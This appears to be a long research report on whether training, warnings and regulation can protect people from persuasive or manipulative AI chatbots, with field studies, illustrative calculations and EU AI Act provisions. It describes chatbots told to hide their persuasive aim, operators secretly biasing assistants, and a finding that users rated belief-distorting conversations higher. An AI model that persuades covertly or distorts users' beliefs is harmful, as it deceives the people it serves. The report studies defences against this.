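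People reported thinking more critically while they used the extension. The advantage disappeared as soon as they read an article without it, and the 424 people who returned a week later showed no consistent benefit. Hoferer and colleagues concluded that people had used the extension as a "crutch." HEC Lausanne's summary of the research, *When Artificial Intelligence amplifies fake news*, suggests that readers may need active learning instead.

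Even the extension's benefit during use is uncertain, because the study measured critical thinking by self-report and the groups with the extension read a different article from the comparison groups. People who had used the extension felt more aware of propaganda but were no better at identifying propagandistic statements.

People used the extension only once, on fixed articles. They might learn more from several weeks with a tool that gradually gave less help. Still, people who use live chatbot alerts such as AI Watchdog might lose their protection in the same way.

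### An illustration with a half-life

A simple calculation shows how much the rate of fading matters. It starts from the 48 percent reduction in AI persuasion that Orchinik and Rand measured right after their warnings. The rest is hypothetical. Suppose the reduction has a half-life of 30 days, meaning that it halves every 30 days:

Reduction after t days = 48% × 0.5^(t/30)

After 90 days, the warning's reduction in persuasion has halved three times, from 48 percent to 6 percent. A chatbot that would move an unwarned voter 8.4 points would then move a warned one 7.9 points. If the voter read the warning in March and the chatbot texted her in October, the reduction would be less than 1 percent.

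Other half-lives give very different results.

| Hypothetical half-life | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 24% | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 30 days | 41% | 24% | 6% |
| 90 days | 45% | 38% | 24% |

With a 30-day half-life, monthly boosters would keep the reduction between 24 and 48 percent, with an average of about 35 percent, if each one restored the full effect. If each booster restored only half of what people had lost, the reduction would eventually vary between 16 and 32 percent. Habituation could also weaken the boosters. If each one reached only 90 percent of the previous peak, the peak reduction would fall to about 14 percent after a year.

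Timing may be a cheaper solution for elections, because their dates are known in advance. The effect of a warning given in the last week of a campaign would have little time to fade. Timing would help less against scams or biased shopping advice, which can come at any time.

A constant half-life is a simplification. If the effects of warnings fade like those of the climate text, quickly at first and then slowly, a half-life estimated from the first week would underestimate the later protection.

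For AI persuasion, nobody has measured the half-life of the training effect, how much of it a booster restores, or how many times a warning can be repeated before people start to ignore it. It is also unknown whether resistance to misleading arguments fades faster or slower than any unwanted resistance to good ones. An experiment on fading would need a separate group for each delay, such as a day, a week, a month and three months, because testing the same people in an earlier conversation could act as a booster.

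## Does training carry over to new situations?

A lasting skill is of little use if people apply it only to problems like the ones they practiced. Training usually carries over to closely related problems and much less to distant ones. The best evidence comes from statistics lessons, brain training, a game for business students and inoculation, none of which involved an AI persuader. Resistance that carries over can also make people reject accurate advice.

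### How far a defense has to carry

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, when a skill carries over to a closely related domain, from far transfer, when the domain is only loosely related. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, give the example of studying algebra, where getting better at geometry as a result would be near transfer and getting better at Chinese would be far transfer. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, by Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, discusses a 1901 theory that a skill is more likely to transfer the more features the old and new tasks share.

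Suppose the voter takes a course in which she learns to spot false dichotomies in written posts about vaccines. To protect her from a persuasive chatbot, what she learned may have to carry over in five ways:

1. **To a new topic.** The chatbot talks about taxes.
2. **To a new technique.** It uses true but one-sided facts instead of false dichotomies.
3. **From fixed text to live conversation.** It answers her objections.
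4. **From an announced test to an unannounced encounter.** Nobody tells her to look for manipulation.
5. **From one chat to months of use.** She gets used to the chatbot and comes to rely on it.

Small losses at each step compound. If the training kept 80 percent of its effect (an invented figure) at each of five steps, it would keep 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, by the end. A 48 percent reduction in persuasion, which Orchinik and Rand measured right after their warnings, would shrink to about 16 percent. A chatbot that moved untrained people 8.4 points would then move a trained person 7.1 points, compared with 4.4 if the training had kept its full effect.

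### Teaching a general rule

A short lesson on a general rule can improve people's reasoning about subjects the lesson didn't cover. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, the rule that a larger random sample tends to give a better estimate of the whole population. Someone who understands this rule will give less weight to a chatbot's claim when the evidence is three satisfied customers.

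In the first experiment, 347 adults and high school students in New Jersey got one of several kinds of training or none. Some read an explanation and watched the experimenter draw samples of gumballs from an urn, others studied three worked examples, and a third group did both, which took about 25 minutes. Everyone then answered questions about everyday situations. In one situation, a traveler plays two slot machines for a few minutes and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better.

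Untrained people used statistical reasoning in 42 percent of their answers, and people who got both kinds of training used it in 64 percent. A one-sentence definition of the law raised the figure only to 44 percent, so the training did more than remind people of something they already knew.

The worked examples all dealt with objectively measurable things, such as sports results. Yet people who studied them improved just as much on questions about lotteries and personal judgments, such as which college to choose, as on questions about measurable things. In a second experiment, with 166 students, Fong and colleagues varied the subject of the examples and again found no advantage for the subject that students had practiced.

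People found it harder to notice that the rule applied than to use it. Across all groups in the first experiment, they reasoned statistically in 75 percent of their answers about obvious games of chance but only 33 percent of those about personal judgments. When they did reason statistically, they did so about equally well in both cases. A chatbot's pitch rarely looks like a statistics problem. If a chatbot describes two families who would gain from a tax plan, the voter has to realize without prompting that two families are a very small sample.

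Fong and colleagues tested people right after the lesson, which they acknowledged could have hidden some loss of transfer. Fong and Nisbett (1991) tested people two weeks after a similar lesson. Performance had dropped on the subject the lesson hadn't covered, though trained people still had an advantage there. Ploger and Wilson (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning*, objected that most of the trained college students still didn't apply the training to the example problems. Both points can be true, since a lesson can help many people even if most of those who take it still make the old mistake.

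Fong and colleagues also tested people who didn't know they were being tested. They phoned 193 men taking an introductory statistics course, half in the first week and half in the last, and pretended to be surveying opinions about sports. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A statistical answer is that an exceptional season is partly luck, which seldom repeats. In the first week, 16 percent gave a statistical answer, compared with 37 percent in the last. The course also helped with a question about batting averages but not with two others, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

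Training sometimes led people to apply the rule where it didn't fit. On three problems in the first experiment, about 16 percent of trained people wrongly objected that a sample was too small, compared with about 10 percent of untrained people. On four other problems, training made no real difference to how often people made this mistake.

### Can training improve thinking in general?

Brain-training programs have tried to strengthen people's thinking as a whole with memory exercises, video games, music and chess. If that worked, trainers wouldn't need to worry about which topics and techniques to cover. Gobet and Sala summarize an analysis of 14 earlier meta-analyses, with 332 samples and 21,968 participants. People got better at tasks similar to those they had practiced. The average effect on unrelated abilities was 0.12 standard deviations, and it fell to zero when the analysis compared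 trained people only with people who did some other activity and corrected for the tendency to publish positive results.

Other researchers dispute such a broad conclusion. Bigand and Tillmann (2022) reanalyzed Sala and Gobet's data on music lessons and found a small but statistically significant benefit of 0.23 standard deviations. They argued that the original analysis had left out near-transfer results for music but kept them for the activities music was compared with.

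Gobet and Sala listed a long-running trial of brain training in nearly 3,000 older adults among the programs without compelling evidence of far transfer. But in *Decades later, brain training lowers dementia risk*, Pease (2026) reports that participants who practiced quick visual tasks and had booster sessions were 25 percent less likely to be diagnosed with dementia over the next 20 years. Only one of the three kinds of training in the trial had this benefit, according to NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026).

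Even if these benefits are real, a lower risk of dementia doesn't make a healthy voter better at judging a chatbot's claims. The lesson on the law of large numbers probably transferred because the new problems shared its structure. Courses on AI persuasion should therefore teach specific rules and have people practice them in conversations like the ones they will have, rather than rely on puzzles or chess.

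### A decision nobody announced

The strongest evidence that training can help people who aren't expecting a test comes from *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019), which studied 290 graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school. The students played a detective game that teaches people to resist confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what they already believe. The game took 80 to 100 minutes and combined explanations, practice problems and personal feedback.

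In a separate class, the students had to decide whether a racing team should enter a race or withdraw at considerable cost. The case was modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. One graph showed the temperatures at which the team's engines had failed, and another showed the temperatures at races without a failure. Only students who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold. Some students played the game before the case, and others were due to play it afterward. The teachers never mentioned the game.

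In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 72.2 percent of the untrained students chose to race, which was the worse choice, compared with 58.8 percent, still a majority, of those who had played the game. The printed paper reports this as a 29 percent reduction, but the percentages work out to about 19 percent, the figure in the journal's abstract.

The trained students also wrote fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but not reliably more arguments against it. They seem to have spent less effort defending the tempting option, which would be a useful habit when a chatbot keeps giving reasons to agree.

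Students picked their own sessions, so the two groups weren't random, and the trained group scored somewhat higher on a short test of reflective thinking. Adjusting for that test and for grades made little difference. The gap was larger among the 94 students who played within three days of the case, before or after (48.0 versus 72.7 percent), and these students were probably more alike. Sellier and colleagues hadn't registered their analysis in advance. Withdrawing was also always the right answer, so the game might just have made students more cautious. They tried to rule this out by adjusting for students' confidence, but a second case in which racing was the better choice would have been a more direct test.

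It is also unclear how well the benefit lasted. Of the students who had played within the previous 11 days, 56.8 percent chose to race, compared with 63.2 percent of those who had played about six or seven weeks earlier. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the second group was too small to rule out that a good part of the benefit had faded.

Researchers could disguise a test of training against AI persuasion in a similar way, for example by inviting trained people, weeks later, to a seemingly unrelated study of an AI shopping assistant. A test with a live persuader would probably be harder than the one in Paris, where the trained students had all the evidence in front of them and nobody argued for the wrong choice.

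### Arguments and topics people haven't seen

Inoculation researchers call it cross-protection when a lesson also protects attitudes it didn't address. In a 2010 meta-analysis, John Banas and Stephen Rains found that inoculation helped people resist new arguments on the issue they were taught about, as well as the arguments it had refuted.

Protection can also spread to related topics. *Examining the “Blanket of Protection” Conferred by Inoculation* (2016) describes an experiment with 118 people who faced attacks on three attitudes that the inoculation hadn't covered. On two of the three, inoculated people changed their minds less than the comparison group. They also felt more threatened and argued back more, and arguing back seemed to be the main reason for the protection.

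The topics in such experiments are usually related. In an earlier one, for example, inoculating young adults against pressure to have unprotected sex also protected their attitudes toward binge drinking. A voter would need protection to spread much further, such as from vaccines to taxes. The results from PERIL and Bihar are more encouraging because people used what they had learned on subjects outside the lesson. But PERIL tested viewers on the same tactic the video had taught.

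There is much less evidence that learning one manipulation technique helps people recognize another. Name-calling and a one-sided list of facts have little in common, so there is little reason to expect that learning to spot one would help much with the other. Trainers may do better to teach a question that applies to both, such as "What would the other side say?"

Cross-protection may also make people resist good arguments, because someone who argues back more on every related topic will sometimes argue against true claims.

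### When resistance blocks good advice

A chatbot can help people by changing their minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and explain what convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to each person's evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

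Later work suggests that the chatbot persuaded people mostly with facts. When Costello and colleagues told it to persuade people without using facts or evidence, the effect disappeared. Misleading AI persuaders also rely on factual claims, so someone who learns to distrust any chatbot that makes a lot of them would also resist helpful chatbots like this one.

Some people with no training resisted the helpful chatbot. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) describes an analysis of the transcripts by Pete Brown and colleagues (2026). Resistance was a central theme among the people most invested in a conspiracy theory. Several dismissed the chatbot as naive, including one who wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another objected that an AI takes whatever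 people write or tell it as the truth, and a third distrusted the official sources it relied on.

These objections sound a lot like what an AI literacy course might teach. Language models do repeat errors from their sources, and official sources are sometimes wrong. But a person can use a true general statement about AI to avoid considering specific evidence. The transcripts can't show that such objections caused the resistance, since committed believers might have found another reason to disagree. Wardle and colleagues also suggest that researchers assess the potential harm of these conversations strengthening the beliefs of people who resist.

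Efforts to fight misinformation can have a similar side effect. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, along with redesigned versions of each, on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All of them reduced belief in false information, but they also made true information seem less credible. None of these experiments used a chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison's study provides more direct evidence, because the partisan warnings it tested made people less willing to accept a chatbot's accurate correction.

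Whether a warning does more good than harm depends partly on how often chatbots mislead people. Suppose a warning reduces misleading persuasion by 48 percent and accurate persuasion by 28 percent. If both kinds of conversation move people equally far and matter equally, the warning breaks even when a share *p* of the conversations are misleading:

0.48 × p = 0.28 × (1 − p), so p ≈ 0.37

The warning would help on balance only if more than about 37 percent of the persuasive conversations were misleading. That figure is only an illustration, because the two percentages come from different warnings. A warning that didn't reduce the effect of accurate persuasion would help no matter how rare misleading chatbots were. Trainers could also limit the harm by asking people to apply a warning only when a chatbot's operator has something to gain.

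### Which steps have researchers tested?

Experiments with AI persuaders have tested only some of the five steps, and mostly within a single session.

| Step | Evidence without an AI persuader | Evidence with an AI persuader |
|---|---|---|
| New topic | A statistics lesson helped equally with untaught subjects right afterward (Fong and colleagues); inoculation protected two of three related attitudes | Orchinik and Rand's warning worked on many political topics, but it didn't teach a skill tied to any one topic |
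| New technique | Inoculation helped against new arguments on the same issue; little evidence on new techniques | No clear test |
| Fixed text to live conversation | Doesn't apply | A tutorial and written briefings may have reduced compliance somewhat, but the results are uncertain |
| Announced test to unannounced encounter | 58.8 percent of trained students made the worse choice, compared with 72.2 percent of untrained ones (Sellier and colleagues) | No clear test |
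| One chat to months of use | No close equivalent | No test |

AI research has added most to the third step. People who took the LLMimic tutorial did multiple-choice exercises and then dealt with an agent that could reply to them, so any benefit had to carry over to a live conversation. People who used Forty, the chatbot for rehearsing refutations, instead practiced in conversation and then faced a fixed text.

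It will be hardest to test whether training still helps after someone has used an assistant for months. A user who has seen it answer hundreds of questions correctly has good reason to stop checking its answers, and may not notice any reason to start again if its operator later biases its advice. Researchers would have to follow people who use an assistant in their daily lives and then secretly bias the advice it gives them, which would be much harder to justify than misleading volunteers about an imaginary hotel.

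## Can training reach enough people?

Training protects only the people who take it, and most people who encounter a short lesson in daily life ignore it. Advertisements can show a lesson to millions of people for a few cents per person, but in two large campaigns fewer than one in five recipients watched much of it. Employers can send training to all their staff, but at a large hospital system many employees closed the training page as soon as it opened. Nobody has tested a program of this size against AI persuaders, so these examples mainly show how many people would skip or quit the training.

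Three easily confused numbers matter. Reach is the share of people who get the chance to see the training, and uptake is the share of those people who go through it. The third is the training's effect on what people do afterward in ordinary life, which is usually the smallest of the three and the hardest to measure.

### Lessons as advertisements

In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues ran two 90-second videos as YouTube ads, one about emotional language and the other the *Star Wars* video on false dichotomies. According to Komissarov, the campaign reached about 5.4 million users. About 967,000 of them, or 18 percent, watched one of the videos.

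Within a day, the researchers showed some of the viewers a headline and asked which manipulation technique it used, if any. The 11,432 viewers who answered did slightly better than 11,200 similar users who hadn't seen the ads. The difference was at most 4.5 percentage points, just under the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. In their online experiments, where people had agreed to watch, the same two videos had effects roughly five to ten times as large, although those experiments used a more detailed test.

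The ads cost about 5 cents for each view of significant length, according to the University of Cambridge. That is at least roughly $1.10 for each additional person who could name the technique a day later. The university says ordinary YouTube ads typically raise brand awareness by no more than 1 percent, so the campaign did well for an advertising campaign. Social Science Space's *Prebunking on YouTube in the Fight Against Misinformation* (2022) reported that Google would run similar videos in Poland and the Czech Republic to counter disinformation about refugees. Google has since shown prebunking videos to hundreds of millions of people.

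That last figure comes from *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later campaign on Instagram. The researchers showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. About 12 percent watched at least half of it. Over the next ten days, the researchers asked some of these viewers whether a headline used fearmongering or a false dilemma. Sixty percent correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38 percent of users who hadn't watched the video. Five months later, the gap was still 22 points.

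This effect is much larger than the one on YouTube but harder to trust. The trained group included only people who had chosen to watch half of an ad about manipulation, while the comparison group included anyone born in certain months. People who sit through such an ad may already be better at this kind of question. That would also explain why the gap didn't shrink. The effect of a short video can fade within days, as Capewell and colleagues found, but a difference in interest between the groups wouldn't fade like that.

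Fewer than 1 percent of the viewers answered the question. The untrained users also did worse than chance, which suggests that the question confused them. Even if the 21-point gain is real, it applies only to the 12 percent who watched, so the average gain among everyone who got the ad would be about 2.6 points. The ad cost $8.25 for every 1,000 times it appeared, or about 16 cents for each person who watched half of it.

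People who can name a technique may still behave as they did before. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in behavior on Twitter (now X) by aiming ads at 967,640 accounts that followed people who had posted misinformation. Half were supposed to get a video about emotional manipulation and half an unrelated one. The researchers found no meaningful change in what people posted or shared.

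The video may still have worked. Twitter targeted only about 30 percent of the accounts on the researchers' list, and about a quarter of those users saw a video, so it reached at most 7.5 percent of the intended audience. The researchers couldn't tell which users had seen it, so they had to measure sharing across the whole group. If the video had cut the sharing of misleading posts by a fifth among people who saw it, sharing across the group would have fallen by only 1.5 percent, which would have been very easy to miss.

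Such a campaign loses people in other ways too. It can change what someone shares only if that person shares misleading posts by mistake rather than out of political loyalty, watches the video, and comes across a misleading post before the lesson fades. An ad about persuasive chatbots would lose people in similar ways. The voter in the earlier example would have to see the ad, watch enough of it to learn something, and still remember it when the political campaign texts her.

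### AI as the trainer

A chatbot can answer questions, so it might hold people's attention better than an ad. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested this on 5,432 registered US voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. GPT-4o prepared some of them for false rumors about voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls. Most had a scripted conversation with it, and about one in ten read an AI-written article with the same content. A comparison group chatted or read about other topics, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two real articles that promoted the rumors.

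The prepared voters ended up 0.32 points lower than the comparison group on a 0-to-10 scale of agreement with the rumors. The comparison group had moved 0.19 points toward the rumors, and the prepared voters had moved 0.13 points away. After the election, 4,385 people answered again, and the difference was 0.20 points.

Prepared voters also believed less in the rumors that their lesson hadn't covered, by 0.48 points right away and 0.44 points at the follow-up. This suggests that the lesson's effect transfers, at least between related topics. But all the rumors were false, so the experiment can't show whether the voters would also have rejected a true report of an election problem.

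Linegar and colleagues expected the chatbot to work better than the article, but it didn't. In a simple comparison, the article lowered agreement with the assigned rumors by 0.66 points, and the chatbot lowered it by 0.29. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and only 624 people were assigned to read articles, so it is too early to conclude that articles are better.

Low uptake may be part of the reason. Of the people sent to a chatbot, 31 percent wrote fewer than three messages. Excluding them and the few who barely glanced at their article raises the overall effect from 0.32 to 0.46 points. Some of that increase could come from differences between people who stay in a conversation and people who leave.

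These people belonged to a survey panel and had agreed to take part. Someone who found the chatbot online would probably have less patience with it. For a specific rumor, an article therefore seems the better choice for now, since it costs less and election officials can check every word before publishing it. A chatbot might be more useful for practicing a skill, as Szabó and colleagues tried to do with Forty, but this experiment didn't test that.

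### Schools

Fewer people drop out of training at school because students have to attend, as in the required class where Wineburg and colleagues taught lateral reading. The course in Bihar suggests that school lessons can have lasting effects.

More schools may start to teach these skills. The OECD has announced that PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds, will cover media and AI literacy in 2029, and a poor result might persuade a government to add lessons.

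Even universal lessons would take decades to reach most adults. Suppose a country starts teaching every 15-year-old in 2027. By 2037, the trained adults will be 18 to 25. If adults are spread about evenly across the ages 18 to 80, that group will be about 13 percent of them. Students can pass on some of what they learn, as the Bihar students seem to have done with their parents. But AI is changing quickly, and advice about the chatbots of 2027 may be of little use by 2030, when the first students turn 18 and can vote.

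### Workplaces

Adults who left school long ago can still get training at work, and nearly every large employer already trains its staff to recognize phishing. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health in one of the largest field tests of whether people can learn to resist deception. The study involved no AI persuader, and its phishing emails couldn't reply to the employees.

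The employer sent each person a fake phishing email about once a month for eight months. The researchers had randomly divided the staff into five groups. In one group, people who clicked the link saw only an error page. In the other four, they saw a training page that gave either general advice or advice about that particular email, as either plain text or an exercise with questions.

Averaged over ten emails, about 14 percent of the untrained staff clicked, compared with about 12 percent of those in the training groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The email's topic made a much bigger difference. Only 1.8 percent of staff clicked on a link about an Outlook password, but 30.8 percent clicked on one about vacation policy. An attacker can therefore gain far more clicks by finding a better story than this training prevents. The same may be true of an AI persuader, which can try many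 approaches.

Most people hardly looked at the training. They closed the page immediately in 37 to 51 percent of sessions, depending on the version, and completed only 24 percent of sessions. They completed repeat sessions about as often as first ones, so fatigue alone doesn't explain the low completion rate.

The program also trained only people who had just clicked, typically about 10 percent of the staff in a given month. Over the eight months, 56 percent of the staff clicked at least once, so people who hadn't clicked in a given month could still need training. Hundreds avoided the first seven emails and then fell for the eighth.

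The few people who finished the exercise with questions may have learned something. Their odds of clicking on a later email were 19 percent lower than those of people who saw the exercise but didn't finish it. If this were only because careful people are more likely to finish, people who finished the plain text should also have clicked less, but they didn't. Practice with feedback also helped people judge news headlines, so a real benefit is plausible.

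Employees also had to take a longer security course every year. Those who had finished it in the past month were about as likely to click as those who had last taken it over a year before. A permanent benefit would produce the same pattern, but that is unlikely because in earlier studies cited by Ho and colleagues, people's scores on security quizzes returned to their starting level within four or five months.

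In an experiment by Lain and colleagues, emails that only warned staff about the consequences of failing another phishing test worked as well as training. The training may therefore have worked mainly by reminding staff that phishing exists. A legal duty on employers to promote AI literacy could have equally modest results if employers can meet it with a page that staff don't read.

The table compares the main programs.

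| Program | Reach | Uptake | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ads | About 5.4 million users | 18% watched | At most 4.5 points better at naming a technique, within a day |
| Instagram ads | 375,597 users | 12% watched at least half | 21 points better at naming a technique, but the groups may have differed from the start |
| Twitter ads | Meant for 967,640 accounts | At most 7.5% saw a video | No detectable change in posting or sharing |
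| AI chat or article (Linegar and colleagues) | 5,432 voters, including the comparison group | 69% of those sent to a chatbot wrote at least three messages | Agreement with rumors 0.32 points lower out of 10, then 0.20 after the election |
| School course in Bihar | About 13,500 students, including the comparison group | Varied; most benefits required three of the four classes | 0.26 standard deviations better at judging health claims after four months |
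| Phishing training (Ho and colleagues) | 19,789 employees, including the comparison group | 24% of sessions completed | 1.7 points fewer clicks |

### How the losses multiply

A simple calculation shows what such losses could do to a defense against AI persuasion. Suppose a program reaches 30 percent of adults and half of them complete it. It reduces AI's influence on them by 48 percent at first, as Orchinik and Rand's warnings did, and half of that protection remains when they meet an AI persuader. The average reduction across all adults is then:

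0.30 × 0.50 × 0.48 × 0.50 = 0.036

If a chatbot would move untrained adults by 8.4 points on average, training would reduce its average effect on the population by only 3.6 percent, to 8.1 points. This is only an illustration, because only the 48 percent figure comes from an experiment, and the calculation assumes that the chatbot would affect everyone equally without training.

The next table shows what happens if one of the four figures improves and the others stay the same.

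| Figure that improves | Result if it rises by 10 percentage points | Result if it rises to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Reach (30%) | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| Uptake (50%) | 4.3% | 7.2% |
| Initial reduction (48%) | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| Share of the protection that remains (50%) | 4.3% | 7.2% |

Wider reach helps most because reach starts lowest and has the most room to grow. But a program that reaches more people may hold the attention of a smaller share of them. If an ad reached every adult but only 12 percent took in the lesson, as on Instagram, the average reduction would be 2.9 percent, less than the original 3.6 percent. Organizers should therefore pay attention to the share of all adults who complete the training, which is 15 percent in the first example and 12 percent in this one.

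Even if every adult completed the training, the average reduction would be only 24 percent. For a larger reduction, the training would have to work better or last longer, perhaps with boosters.

### Who gets left out

The people who need training most may be the least likely to complete it. Suppose a chatbot moves one-fifth of adults by 16 points and everyone else by 6, for an average of 8. As before, 15 percent of adults complete the training and keep a 24 percent reduction in the chatbot's effect, but only 5 percent of the easily persuaded group completes it, compared with 17.5 percent of the others. The average reduction then falls from 3.6 to 3.0 percent. It is only 1.2 percent for the easily persuaded group and 4.2 percent for everyone else.

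Nobody has measured whether uptake of training is related to vulnerability to AI persuasion, but there are reasons to expect that it is. People from poorer backgrounds often have fewer resources for training that takes time and effort, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Boosting decision-making skills*. They might be less likely to drop out of courses on simple rules than courses on natural frequencies.

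Programs that rely on volunteers will mostly attract people who are already interested. *What we know about reducing misinformation*, a review of such programs, covers field studies that required people to sign up, and it suggests that prebunking may have a "reach deficit" as a result. Ads can reach people who wouldn't sign up, but viewers can still skip them.

Training can easily miss older adults. Retired people no longer get training at school or work, and the Instagram campaign excluded everyone over 34. Libraries, banks and doctors' offices might reach more of them, but it is unclear how many would take a course there.

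Heavy users of companion chatbots may be especially hard to motivate to take training. Komissarov cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, which found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs or take decisions away from them. Claude is a general-purpose assistant, but people who use a chatbot for companionship could well react the same way. Someone who enjoys these conversations has little reason to take a course on their dangers. Komissarov also acknowledges that the course described in the paper deals more with the mistakes people make when using AI than with their emotional attachment to it.

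Trainers could make lessons shorter and simpler, or pay people to finish them, but some people will still never take one. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development therefore warns policymakers against shifting responsibility from companies to individuals. If a government relied on training alone, the people who missed it would have no protection from a manipulative chatbot.

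## How does training compare with regulating AI systems?

Laws and technical limits on AI systems can protect people who never receive training. In experiments, disclosing a chatbot's aim halved its influence, and instructing a chatbot to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. These effects are at least as large as those of the best warnings. But measures applied to AI systems constrain only the developers and operators who adopt them, and a dishonest operator can evade them in several ways.

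### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers AI persuasion in three places. Article 5 bans some kinds of manipulation, Article 50 requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI, and Article 4 deals with AI literacy.

The ban on manipulation took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law. The current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the law that marks this year's changes. An AI system breaks the ban if it meets four conditions:

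1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People make a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A chatbot that poses as a doctor and talks a sick person out of treatment would probably meet all four conditions. An assistant that steers a traveler to an overpriced hotel might not, because the harm is small. A campaign chatbot is even less likely to meet them. If it gives only accurate facts that favor its candidate, it may not count as deceptive, and it is unclear whether a changed vote counts as harm. The ban also concerns decisions, so a chatbot that changes only what people believe seems to fall outside it.

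It would often be hard to prove that someone would otherwise have decided differently. Experiments can measure a chatbot's average effect on a group, but they can't identify which members it influenced. However, the ban also covers distorting a group's behavior, so a regulator could perhaps use an experiment with the same chatbot as evidence.

A related ban covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm, but it doesn't require deception, so it could apply to a companion chatbot that uses an elderly user's affection to sell her something ruinous, even if the chatbot never lies.

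The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It left both manipulation bans unchanged but added a ban, effective December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The new ban applies to a developer even if the system has another purpose, as long as such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards. The amending law mentions refusal training, content filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards.

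The manipulation bans have no such clause. Lawmakers could add one requiring developers to take reasonable steps against foreseeable manipulation by their customers. It would be harder to enforce, though, because manipulation is harder to recognize than a sexual image, even for AI tools built to detect it.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the new rules the same day, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Companies that provide chatbots must design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. They are exempt when this is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person, according to Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, which reproduces the legal text. The law firm William Fry reports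 that the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the exception narrowly. This duty does not require companies to disclose what a chatbot's operator wants from the user.

Article 4 is the closest the AI Act comes to requiring training, and the July amendments weakened it. Companies that provide or use AI systems previously had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Now they only have to take measures to help staff develop AI literacy, and they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council said that strict duties don't suit every kind of company and especially burden smaller ones. The Commission and national governments now have to help companies, for instance by publishing practical examples.

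Neither version required companies to train the public. A firm whose chatbot texts voters has to think about the AI literacy of the employees who run the chatbot, but it has no duty to teach the voters.

### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

Labeling a chatbot as AI does little to reduce its influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment run in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. 1,500 UK adults each talked with GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policy issues. The chatbot argued for the policy on behalf of a campaign, and was told to use facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. Only the disclosure varied between groups.

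| What people saw | Shift toward the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| An "AI-generated" label before and during the chat | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The researchers ruled out that the label alone changed persuasion by more than 3.7 points in either direction. About 98 percent of the people who saw the label remembered it afterward, so they hadn't overlooked it, but they already knew they were talking to an AI. Nearly 30 percent of the people who saw no label even remembered seeing one.

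The fuller disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points (confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2) after adjustment for differences between issues. It seemed to help on all 60 issues, though the researchers had chosen issues on which chatbots persuade people relatively easily.

A simple example shows why knowing a chatbot's aim matters more than knowing that it is an AI. Suppose a chatbot tells a voter five of the ten relevant facts about a tax plan, and all five favor the plan. She wonders whether the ten facts are nine to one in favor or evenly split.

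If the chatbot picked its facts at random, all five would be favorable half the time in the lopsided case, but only once in 252 in the balanced case. After hearing five favorable facts, she would be right to conclude that the case is almost certainly lopsided. But if the chatbot mentions only favorable facts, she would hear five of them in either case, so she can't learn from them how much there is to say against the plan.

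She can learn which kind of chatbot she is talking to from a disclosure of its aim, but not from an AI label. Even with the disclosure, she may find some of the five facts convincing in themselves, which could be one reason it only halved the chatbot's influence.

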